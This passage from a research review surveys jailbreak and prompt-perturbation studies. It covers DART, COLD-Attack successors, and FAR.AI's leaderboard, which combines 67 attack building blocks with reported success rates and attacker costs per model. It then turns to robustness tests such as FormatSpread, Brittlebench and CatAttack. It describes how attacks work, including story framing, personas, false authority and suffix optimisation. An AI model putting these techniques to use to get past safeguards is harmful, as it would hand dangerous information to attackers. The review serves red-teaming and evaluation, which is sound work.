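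DART did better than other methods that stayed about as close to the original prompt. On Vicuna, it succeeded on 3.9% of prompts, with a similarity of 0.74 to the originals. A paraphrasing model trained by reinforcement learning had a similarity of 0.69 but succeeded on only 1.1%, less than the rate for unedited prompts. Asking a language model to rewrite the prompt, with three successful examples to imitate, raised the rate to 2.0% but lowered the similarity to 0.40. Five training runs of DART with different random seeds gave similar average harm scores.

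DART also made harmless instructions cause failures. On Vicuna, the success rate for these prompts rose from 0% without edits to 3.1% at ε = 0.5 and 45.1% at ε = 2. The paper's relevance figures for them are less trustworthy because they are identical at ε = 0.5 and ε = 2 for all three models, which suggests a copying error.

Every edited prompt starts from a known reference prompt, so a tester can group the reference prompts by topic and count the failures in each group. An unrestricted search could find all its failures on one easy topic and leave the others untested. Nöther and colleagues applied DART to Vicuna at ε = 0.5, using prompts labelled by type of harm. The model failed most often on controversial and adult topics, where it produced slurs, insults and sexual content. Failures on self-harm, terrorism and privacy were rare.

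The judge may explain part of this pattern, since a toxicity classifier reacts to offensive language and could miss dangerous instructions in polite prose. A low rate also shows only that DART's one edit per prompt rarely worked, and grouping by topic doesn't show which styles of attack would succeed.

### Successors on newer models

Nöther and colleagues do not appear to have published a follow-up on newer models, but other researchers have rerun and extended COLD-Attack. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, measured the original method's success rate at 35% on Llama-3-8B and 13% on Qwen2.5-7B. The rerun used only 300 steps and a different judge, so these low rates don't prove that newer models resist the attack. The success rate fell to 51% even on Vicuna, one of the original targets.

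The researchers' own method keeps COLD-Attack's optimiser but changes the opening it aims for. In each round, it samples responses from the target model, picks the most harmful relevant one, and adjusts a short suffix to make that response more likely. It succeeded on all 100 test requests for each of 40 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, including small Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. The researchers set no limit on the number of rounds, so the average number needed is more informative than the perfect success rate. It ranged from 1.6 for Llama-3.1-8B to 65 for GPT-OSS-20B. The judge used the same criteria as the scorer that guided the search, so the search may sometimes have succeeded by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

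Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that COLD-Attack loses precision when it converts scores to text at the end. Their method works with actual tokens throughout. A diffusion language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text, proposes words that fit the context on both sides. The program then keeps the proposal that best combines low perplexity with a high probability that the target model's reply opens agreeably. The attack is gray-box because it needs the target's token probabilities but not its gradients.

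On 48 requests, this method succeeded 85% of the time on Llama-3-8B, 98% on Qwen2.5-7B, 100% on Mistral-7B and 71% on Llama-3-70B. GCG's success rates were 0%, 69%, 77% and 4%. The researchers ran all the targets in a compressed 4-bit form, which seems to have hurt GCG, since it reached 25% on the uncompressed Llama-3-8B. They also used judge models to help choose each final prompt from a pool of candidates, and didn't compare the method with COLD-Attack.

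The trade-off between closeness and success also appears on newer models, even when no optimisation is used. In *Furina*, Wu, Zhang and Gao (2026) rewrote AdvBench requests at four levels of looseness and sampled eight responses to each version. A request counted as a success if any of the eight was unsafe.

| Version of the request | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 2% | 2% |
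| Some words replaced | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Sentence structure changed | 1% | 26% | 11% |
| Thoroughly reworded | 19% | 26% | 56% |
| Placed in a research or educational story | 42% | 90% | 77% |

The judge counted even partial or hedged information as unsafe, so the rates are higher than they would be under a stricter definition of "unsafe". But the number of samples was the same at every level, so repeated sampling doesn't explain the rise.

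### Closeness and meaning

Wu and colleagues intended every version to keep the harmful purpose. On Llama 2, an internal signal associated with refusal fell from 0.68 for the original requests to 0.08 for the loosest rewrites. The signal could fall this way either because the rewrites hid the harmful purpose from the model or because they were less harmful requests, so whether they kept that purpose needs checking.

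COLD-Attack's closeness term can't detect when a change in word order changes the meaning, because it averages the embeddings of separate tokens. "Do bees calm beekeepers?" and "Do beekeepers calm bees?" have the same average, so their similarity is a perfect 1. *DiffusionAttacker* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of average in a method that rewrites a request until the target model's internal state resembles its state for harmless prompts. That goal particularly favors rewrites that make the request harmless, and the closeness term may not prevent them.

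Guo and colleagues checked their rewrites with automatic scores, including BERTScore, which compares words in context. The rewrites averaged 0.71 to 0.74 on BERTScore, close to the 0.75 for GPT-4's paraphrases. But in one printed example, the rewrite replaces "chaos" with the milder "confusion". Their GPT-4 judge provides some indirect evidence that the rewrites kept the original purpose, since it assessed whether the response served the malicious request.

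DART's embeddings represent whole prompts, and DART checked the results by hand. However, the manual check was whether the response related to the original prompt, which is a weaker test than whether the original and edited prompts ask for the same thing. In one example at ε = 0.5, a request for a café slogan became a jumble of words that included "blood", and Vicuna offered coffee "with a side of blood". The response is still a café slogan, but the edit introduced the mention of blood.

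The similarity figures also give reason to doubt that DART's edits preserve meaning. Morris and colleagues found that people agreed, on average, that edited sentences kept their meaning at a cosine similarity of 0.98. DART's averages under its tightest limit were 0.86 to 0.92. The two studies used different encoders, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a similarity of 0.9 doesn't prove that two prompts mean the same thing.

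Turbal and colleagues use the term "jailbreak tax" for success gained by weakening the request. They estimate it by scoring how fully the response meets the harmful request, which again examines the response instead of the prompt. A more direct check would follow *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022), in which five people rated whether each edited sentence kept the original's meaning. For jailbreaks, raters could compare the two prompts without seeing the response, and a tester could count only successes from pairs the raters judged equivalent.

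## FAR.AI's security leaderboard: combining 67 known techniques at random

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI published in July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, combined the blocks at random, and counted how many combinations worked on four leading commercial models. They never adjusted an attack in response to a model's answers. COLD-Attack and DART search for the most damaging version of a particular prompt, whereas this test uses a random sample to estimate what share of a huge set of possible attacks would succeed.

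### The building blocks

| Kind of block | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the request, for example inside a story or an unfinished document |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds context or pressure, such as a persona or a false claim of authority |
| Transform | 17 | Changes the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed second message after the model's first response |

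Most of the techniques come from papers, code repositories and online forums, and FAR.AI developed a few itself. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public ones as general templates because developers often block the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, compares many of the most effective techniques to social engineering of "a rather credulous individual". Almost none of the techniques work alone. AILuminate applies its attacks one at a time and isn't designed to measure the effect of combining them.

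A complete attack, or variant, has one core strategy, any selection of augmentations, at most one transform and at most one follow-up. (Models often can't read text that has been through several transforms.) For the beekeeping question, a variant might put the question in a story, give the model the role of a retired beekeeper, translate the text, and then ask for more detail. The number of combinations is:

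23 × 2^21 × 18 × 7 ≈ 6 billion

Here 2^21 is the number of ways to select augmentations, and the 18 transform options and 7 follow-up options each include "none". Some blocks can't be combined, which leaves hundreds of millions of valid variants.

Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 of these at random, about 43 for each core strategy. An experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand from the same blocks, also spread evenly over the core strategies. The "expert" results therefore reflect one person's judgement.

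### Universal jailbreaks and the three-stage funnel

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of them ask for technical information that is dangerous whatever the reason for wanting it, and the other half state a harmful purpose openly. FAR.AI calls a variant a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. (The description of the procedure says "at least 75%", which would be 54 of 72.)

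Sending every variant with every request to all four models would have taken over two million attempts. Timm and colleagues used a funnel instead, which drops weak variants early. They applied it separately for each model and domain:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Success rate needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

The funnel should discard few working jailbreaks. If the eight requests in the first stage are typical of their domain, a variant with a true success rate of 75% has a 2.7% chance of failing that stage, while one with a true rate of 25% has an 89% chance.

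To measure the effect of repeated sampling alone, Timm and colleagues also sent each unedited request ten times and counted it as answered if at least one response was harmful. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. All 17 were technical requests with no stated harmful purpose. Once a jailbreak was in place, however, requests that stated a harmful purpose were barely harder to get answered than the others, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

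### How accurate the judge was

GPT-5.4-mini scored each response on whether it complied, whether it was relevant to the request, and how much of a list of harmful details it covered. A response had to pass on all three to count as a success. Newer models often reply helpfully but leave out the dangerous part, so an agreeable opening is no longer good evidence that an attack succeeded.

FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 responses to check the judge and agreed with it on 89.0%. The judge marked 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. These error rates were 2.9% and 28.5% before a second review, which covered only the 84 responses on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed. The review could therefore improve the judge's figures but not worsen them.

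The missed successes matter because the threshold for a universal jailbreak is high. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes for every variant, a variant that worked every time would score about 76% on average and barely pass. In biology the judge missed 33%, so the same variant would score about 67% and usually fail. The misses are probably concentrated among borderline responses, since ten of the expert's variants passed in biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Even so, the published counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low.

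The labelled responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Of these, only Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the four main models. The labellers found no real successes in 200 randomly chosen responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the judge is unlikely to have missed many successes in those two models' responses.

Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks could cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but Zhu and colleagues later found almost no loss in newer models. Timm and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse.

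### Results

| Target model | Random variants | Rate (95% interval) | Expert variants | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 6.3% (5.0–8.0%) | 385 of 500 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 1.8% (1.1–2.8%) | 231 of 500 | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0% (0–0.4%) | 0 of 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0% (0–0.4%) | 0 of 500 | 0% |

The differences between models are far too large to be due to chance. If 1.8% of random variants worked on Claude, as they did on Gemini, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be well under one in a million. The security company F5 (2026), which used a different set of attacks, also ranked Claude Fable 5 as the most secure model on its list and Grok 4.5 as the least secure.

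Newer models were not always safer. In four of the five domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The exception was biology, where the expert's jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.3 but not on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which it tested two weeks before their successors.

Random variants produced no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. Filters that act before the model generates anything probably explain much of this. When Timm and colleagues sent the biological requests without an attack, these filters blocked at least 80% of them on every model. Gemini's filter blocked almost nothing in the other domains, where the model was much more vulnerable to attack. Claude's filter blocked every request in all five domains.

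Gleave attributes the difference to developers having started with biology and to harmful requests being easier to define there than in chemistry, where much of the dangerous knowledge also has ordinary industrial uses. The difference may not have lasted. In Gray Swan's tests, which use different attacks, the newer Gemini 4 Neon was about as easy to break for biological weapons (a 6.2% chance per attempt) as for chemical ones.

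### What zero in 1,000 supports

If a share p of all variants are universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 random draws include none is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is 0.30%, so a larger share would probably have produced at least one success. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3 divided by the number of draws.

The intervals in the table use the Wilson method, which gives a slightly higher bound because it allows for error in both directions. With zero successes in n draws, its upper limit is:

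z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / 1,003.84 = 0.38%

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The limit depends on the number of draws and not on how many variants exist, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about equally precise in a small country and a large one. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,800 draws.

Even 0.38% of 100 million valid variants, a low estimate of the total, would be 380,000 universal jailbreaks. The limit also applies only to random combinations of these 67 blocks. It doesn't cover new techniques or attackers who choose their combinations well.

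The expert's 500 failures on Claude and GPT are not a random sample, so the formula doesn't apply to them. They may still be the stronger evidence, because nearly half of the same 500 variants worked on Gemini and over three quarters worked on Grok.

Attacks may have produced harmful responses even when the count is zero. A variant that succeeded on 60% of the cyber requests would not count as universal, but it would often be enough for an attacker with one question.

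### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's main cost figures are averages, calculated by dividing the amount spent on random variants by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The result is about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. FAR.AI counts only the fees for using the models and assumes that the attacker already has its software.

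*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the launch announcement, claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. The technical results contradict this. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. Most of the jailbreaks made by combining techniques at random worked in only one domain, and none worked in biology.

An attacker needs only one working jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. In this calculation, the attacker tries each variant on 8 requests and, if at least half succeed, tests it on up to 103 to make sure it is reliable. The expected cost is:

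price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × redundancy factor

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 5% of variants pass the first check and 2% are universal. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per variant and tries 50 variants, which costs about $32. A redundancy factor of 3 would raise this to $96.

The redundancy factor is larger when the successful variants share many of the same blocks. FAR.AI reasons that ten versions of one trick expose fewer separate weaknesses than ten different tricks. But an attacker who tries variants in random order would find the first success equally soon in both cases. The factor helps a developer who wants to know how many weaknesses to fix, but it overstates the effort a random search takes.

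These are the estimates with the quick check and without it:

| Target model | Attacker | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | With quick check | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5 | Without | $719 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | With quick check | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Without | $3,300 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

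The choice of measure can change which domain looks weakest. In the launch announcement, cyber is Grok 4.5's weakest domain, with an average cost of $24, but in the table it is the most expensive of Grok's four domains. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the order of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

Where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues cannot calculate the cost of finding one by dividing by the number found, so they use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the share of variants that work. If at most 0.3% work, an attacker has to try at least 333 on average. Multiplying that number by the cost per variant gives a lower bound on the attacker's cost, which they report as more than $14,200.

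This bound is less informative than it looks. The published figure is the same for all four models and both kinds of attacker, even though the formula depends on the price per attempt and on whether the attacker makes the quick check. It appears to be one common ceiling rather than a separate estimate for each model. The paper also describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend, but it is a bound on the average cost. If 0.3% of variants worked, about 9% of attackers would find one within 33 tries, after spending at most a tenth of the average.

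### Random draws compared with an expert's choices

Timm and colleagues say the expert's variants produced roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The counts were 6 times as high for Grok and 13 times as high for Gemini, but the expert had half as many variants, so the rates per variant were 12 and 26 times as high. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

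The random draws help explain why. They include or leave out each block independently, so a block's average effect is the success rate of variants with it minus the rate of variants without it. The five blocks the expert favoured most relative to random selection all raised the success rate. Five blocks the expert never used had almost no effect or lowered it, and a random variant often contains several blocks like these.

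Gleave thinks people are better than automated search at recognising which combinations will work widely. The results don't separate this skill from the simpler one of leaving out bad blocks. Drawing new variants at random from only the helpful blocks would show how much of the gap remains.

Both approaches found weaknesses in much the same places. Timm and colleagues calculated the average success rate for each of the five domains on Grok and Gemini, then ranked the ten results separately for the random variants and the expert's. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert attacked the same weak points more effectively but did not find new ones.

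A developer could therefore use random tests, which take little effort, to decide which domains need work first. The success rates would be misleading, because a skilled attacker may succeed about half the time in a domain where 2% of random combinations work. Random testing also exaggerated the difference between the two models. Grok's rate was 3.5 times Gemini's with random variants but only 1.7 times with the expert's.

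With only ten results, the correlation is imprecise, and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 0.98. The expert also had to use the same 67 blocks, so an attacker with other techniques might find weaknesses in domains that look strong here.

### Attacks that adapt to the target

Timm and colleagues left out every method that learns from the target's responses or internal workings, including GCG. These methods have to search against a live model, and repeating the search for so many variants and requests would cost too much. GCG could attack these closed models only by transfer from other models, which Gleave believes has become less effective as developers' training methods have diverged. He thinks the strongest approach combines social engineering, which brings the attack close to working, with black-box optimisation, which then makes it reliable.

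Leaving out adaptive attacks probably favours the strongest models most. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revised the prompt repeatedly.

People can adapt too. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, experts at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every leading model they tested, some in minutes and others in hours. Gleave estimates that a determined expert could break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks. FAR.AI therefore presents its test as a minimum standard, which a model can pass without being secure.

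The first version also leaves out models with downloadable weights, which Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break. Some models fail against a single technique. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but up to 99.4% when the requests used one reusable technique.

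## Prompt edits in reasoning and knowledge tests

A typo in a harmless mathematics problem can make a model give a wrong answer, so controlled edits can also find failures of reasoning and knowledge. These failures are easier to check than jailbreaks because most test questions have one correct answer. But the tester still has to make sure that the edit didn't change the question's meaning and that the scoring rule accepts correct answers in unexpected forms.

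### Invariance tests

Software testers often don't know what a program's correct output is, which is called the oracle problem. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes a way around it called metamorphic testing. The tester runs the program on related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list should give the same result for a shuffled copy of the list.

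Ribeiro and colleagues adapted this idea for language models in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a testing method called CheckList. An invariance test applies an edit that shouldn't change the answer, such as a typo or a different place name, and counts a changed answer as a failure. If M(x) is the model's answer to the base prompt x, and x′ is the edited prompt, the model passes when:

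M(x′) = M(x)

CheckList also has directional tests, in which the edit should change the answer in a known way. Neither kind of test requires knowing the correct answer or judging whether the output is harmful.

A model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice. Most of the studies below instead use questions with known answers and report the change in accuracy, which can hide failures of invariance. If an edit turns ten of 100 answers from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only two points even though 18 answers have changed.

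*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 rules. The models failed 18% of the tests on average, and up to 80% for individual rules. Some of these failures were false positives, because a misspelling or paraphrase had changed the meaning of the input. For free-text answers, the researchers needed a similarity score to decide whether two answers matched, so errors in that score affected the results. Models that sample their answers can also produce false positives, because they may answer the same unedited question differently on two runs.

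### FormatSpread and changes of layout

The layout of a prompt should not affect the answer. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested this on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using a grammar they wrote to generate equivalent layouts. Each part of the prompt has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and the text itself. The grammar can change the separators, spacing, capitals in the labels and numbering of options, but not the words.

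Their program, FormatSpread, looks for the best and worst layouts for a task:

spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

Testing every layout on every question would require too many model answers. FormatSpread tests layouts on small batches of questions and gives more batches to those that could still be the best or worst. With 51,200 answers per task, its estimate was within one point of the true spread, while dividing the answers equally among layouts gave an estimate within four points.

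With only ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across models and settings, and a few tasks had spreads above 70. In one task, Llama-2-7B had to sort passages into four types of stereotype. Its accuracy was 4.3% with colons after the labels and 82.6% without them. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the version with colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong labels.

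Spread is the gap between two extremes, so it can only grow as a tester tries more layouts. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 to 20 layouts would add at least five points to the spread on about 17% of tasks. With 320 layouts, the median spread was 17.1 points for Llama-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5's spread reached 56 points on its worst task.

The effects were also hard to predict. Layouts that suited one model often didn't suit another. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes to a layout, one after the other, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what would happen if the three accuracies were in random order. A tester therefore can't find the worst layout by repeatedly making small changes and keeping the harmful ones.

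### Does the sensitivity come from the scoring?

All of these models are now very old, and Sclar and colleagues' scoring may have exaggerated the effect. For most models, they took the most probable of the permitted answers as the model's choice. When they instead required the response to begin with the exact answer, the share of small layout changes that moved accuracy by at least five points rose from 11% to 24%.

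Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring causes much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates with different instructions and answer formats. When they scored Gemma-2-9B by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another language model compared the responses with the correct answers.

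(The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the model judge, which must be wrong. Twelve accuracies with a range of 17 points have a standard deviation of at least 3.5. The range was probably 1.7 points.)

A model judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a rule that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. The problem is scoring that misses correct answers, which a well-written rule can avoid.

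The evidence is strong for average accuracy but weaker for individual questions. People labelled the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model's answers under all 12 templates:

| Benchmark | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
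| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the changes. Hua and colleagues present the other 73%, where correctness didn't change with the template, as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But a red-teamer who needs only one wrong answer would find one on every question in the 27% by trying all the templates. Average accuracy can stay almost constant because answers that become wrong and answers that become right cancel out.

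Model rankings also remained less stable on hard questions. Under the model judge, the average correlation between rankings from different templates was 0.95 on ARC-Challenge and 0.90 on GPQA Diamond across all seven models. Among the four open models, which were closer in ability, it was 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. The three commercial models probably raised the overall figures by ranking above the open models every time.

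These templates change only the instructions around a question, so the results can't show whether sensitivity to typos or irrelevant sentences also comes from scoring.

### Typos and layout on newer models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with four groups of edits. Word-level edits include typos and extra spaces. Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. The other groups add context, such as a persona, or paraphrase the question. The table gives the loss from the most harmful edit in each group, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks:

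| Target model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding hardly affected the two commercial models, but word-level edits affected them about as much as they affected the open models. Greater model size has not eliminated the problem, although the edits were severe, since each word had a 50% chance of receiving a typo by default. The figures are also for the worst edit in each group, so they overstate the effect of a typical edit.

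The edits rarely changed the meaning of the questions. The program that added typos left equations alone, and a model judge found that only five of 2,400 edited questions had lost information needed for the answer. Three people checked a smaller sample and mostly agreed with the judge.

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the edits. Let q be the share of versions of a question that the model answers correctly. The variation splits into two parts:

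total variance = variance of q between questions + average of q(1 − q)

If a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, q(1 − q) is zero and the difficulty of the questions explains all of the variance. If it gets every question right in half of its versions, q is always 0.5 and the edits explain all of the variance. In practice, edits accounted for about half of the variance on most of the open models and more than a quarter on the commercial ones. These figures may overstate the effect on GPT-5, because it answered each version only once and sampling can also change an answer.

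A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though even one swap between two closely matched models counts as a change. The correlation between rankings before and after an edit was about 0.9 for split words and 0.65 for padding with quotation marks or line breaks.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested lighter edits on a newer model, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has also since replaced. They edited 10% of the words, either replacing one character with that of a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent characters. Replacements lowered average accuracy across four tasks from 90.8% to 81.5%, and swaps lowered it to 85.8%.

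Reasoning before answering didn't eliminate the losses. With GPT-5.4's reasoning set to high, wrong keys lowered its score by 14.7 points instead of 9.3. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the loss larger, but with 100 questions per task, chance could explain the difference. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss from three word-level edits fell slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

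Other 2026 results also show large differences between models. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random edits cut accuracy by 6.9% on GPT-5-nano and 22.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They reduced accuracy more than mildly toxic wording did on six of the seven models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models with increasingly severe edits. Accuracy fell gradually over the first four levels and sharply at the fifth, where o4-mini scored 65%, down from a baseline of 98%. But the fifth level included questions with impossible premises, which a model should respond to differently, so the sharp drop isn't a failure of invariance.

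### CatAttack and irrelevant sentences

Another kind of edit adds a sentence to the question without changing the original text. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) introduces CatAttack, a method for finding sentences that make models fail at mathematics. GPT-4o edits a problem, DeepSeek V3 tries to solve it, and a judge compares the answer with the correct one. GPT-4o then revises the edit, for up to 20 rounds.

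The search for prompt edits used DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model than the intended target, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. It made V3 fail on 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had originally solved, and R1 also gave wrong answers to 114 of these edited problems. People then checked those 114 and found that only 60% still had their original meaning, and that R1's answer was actually wrong on about 80% of that subset. That leaves roughly 55 genuine failures, so the unchecked count would have overstated the transfer rate by about a factor of two.

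From these failures, Rajeev and colleagues chose three sentences that anyone could add to any problem. They tested them on 225 new problems with R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The table gives the error rate as a multiple of the rate without an added sentence:

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save part of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| A remark that cats sleep most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
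| A question suggesting a particular number as the answer | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| At least one of the three succeeds | 3.0 | 2.83 |

According to the abstract, the remark about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but the table shows no effect on R1 and a small effect on the other model.

The threefold increase in the last row has a different flaw. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but each problem had three chances to fail in the higher figure. If the 1.5% is a one-attempt rate, adding three sentences that have no effect, one per attempt, could still produce an error on up to 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4% of problems. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives up to 8.3%, and the measured rate was 8.0%. Sentences with no effect would probably produce fewer errors than this, because errors tend to recur on the same hard problems. Still, a fair baseline would send the unedited problem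 three times.

The suggested number is the edit most likely to have a real effect on R1, but it isn't truly irrelevant, since a reader might take it as a hint. The counts are also small. Doubling a 1.5% error rate on 225 problems raises the number of errors from about three to about seven.

The sentences also made some responses longer. With one of them added, 28% of R1's responses were more than 1.5 times as long as before, and 16% were more than twice as long. Response lengths also vary between runs of the same problem, so the sentences didn't cause all of the increase.

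Added text may do more harm when it resembles the problem. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) examines simple arithmetic problems with added sentences full of irrelevant numbers. Models gave much more attention (the internal weight a model puts on each earlier token) to the added text when they answered incorrectly. This is only a correlation, but it fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that fillers such as "um" and "you know", which contain no numbers, hardly changed accuracy on any task.

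### Fragile Thoughts and errors in supplied reasoning

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, edited the reasoning that they supplied with a question, not the question itself. They gave 13 models a problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, together with the first steps of a solution, and asked them to finish it. They made five kinds of change to the steps and tested each on 100 problems. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points for seven of the models and the average for all 13:

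| Model | Arithmetic error | Changed units | False claim | Skipped steps | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1 | −3 | −4 | 0 | +1 |
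| Average of all 13 | −18 | −9 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

When asked to continue someone else's solution with an arithmetic error planted in it, the two smallest models lost more than half of their correct answers. GPT-4o mini was given a solution with 42 + 14 = 54 and used the 54 without comment. Gemini 3 Flash pointed out a similar error in another problem and recalculated. A failure on this task shows that the model didn't check the steps it received, but it may still be able to do the arithmetic.

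The "false claim" edit adds a wrong equation and attributes it to the problem's author, but leaves the correct equation in place. It sometimes caused errors unrelated to the false number. Given a prompt in which the author thought 40 + 5 was 4, Ministral 8B misinterpreted the whole question and solved the wrong problem.

Two of the edits measure less than they seem to. Some questions don't specify a unit, so the scoring may reject a correct answer in seconds because the answer key is in hours. The extra steps can also contain the answer. In the paper's example, the question is about a woman's age, and the added text correctly gives it as 19. This could help explain why extra steps never lowered a model's score by more than 6 points.

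Larger models were generally less affected by the arithmetic errors, though Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of the commercial models before they could fit a trend. Differences of a few points between the strongest models could be due to chance.

### The same edit on different tasks

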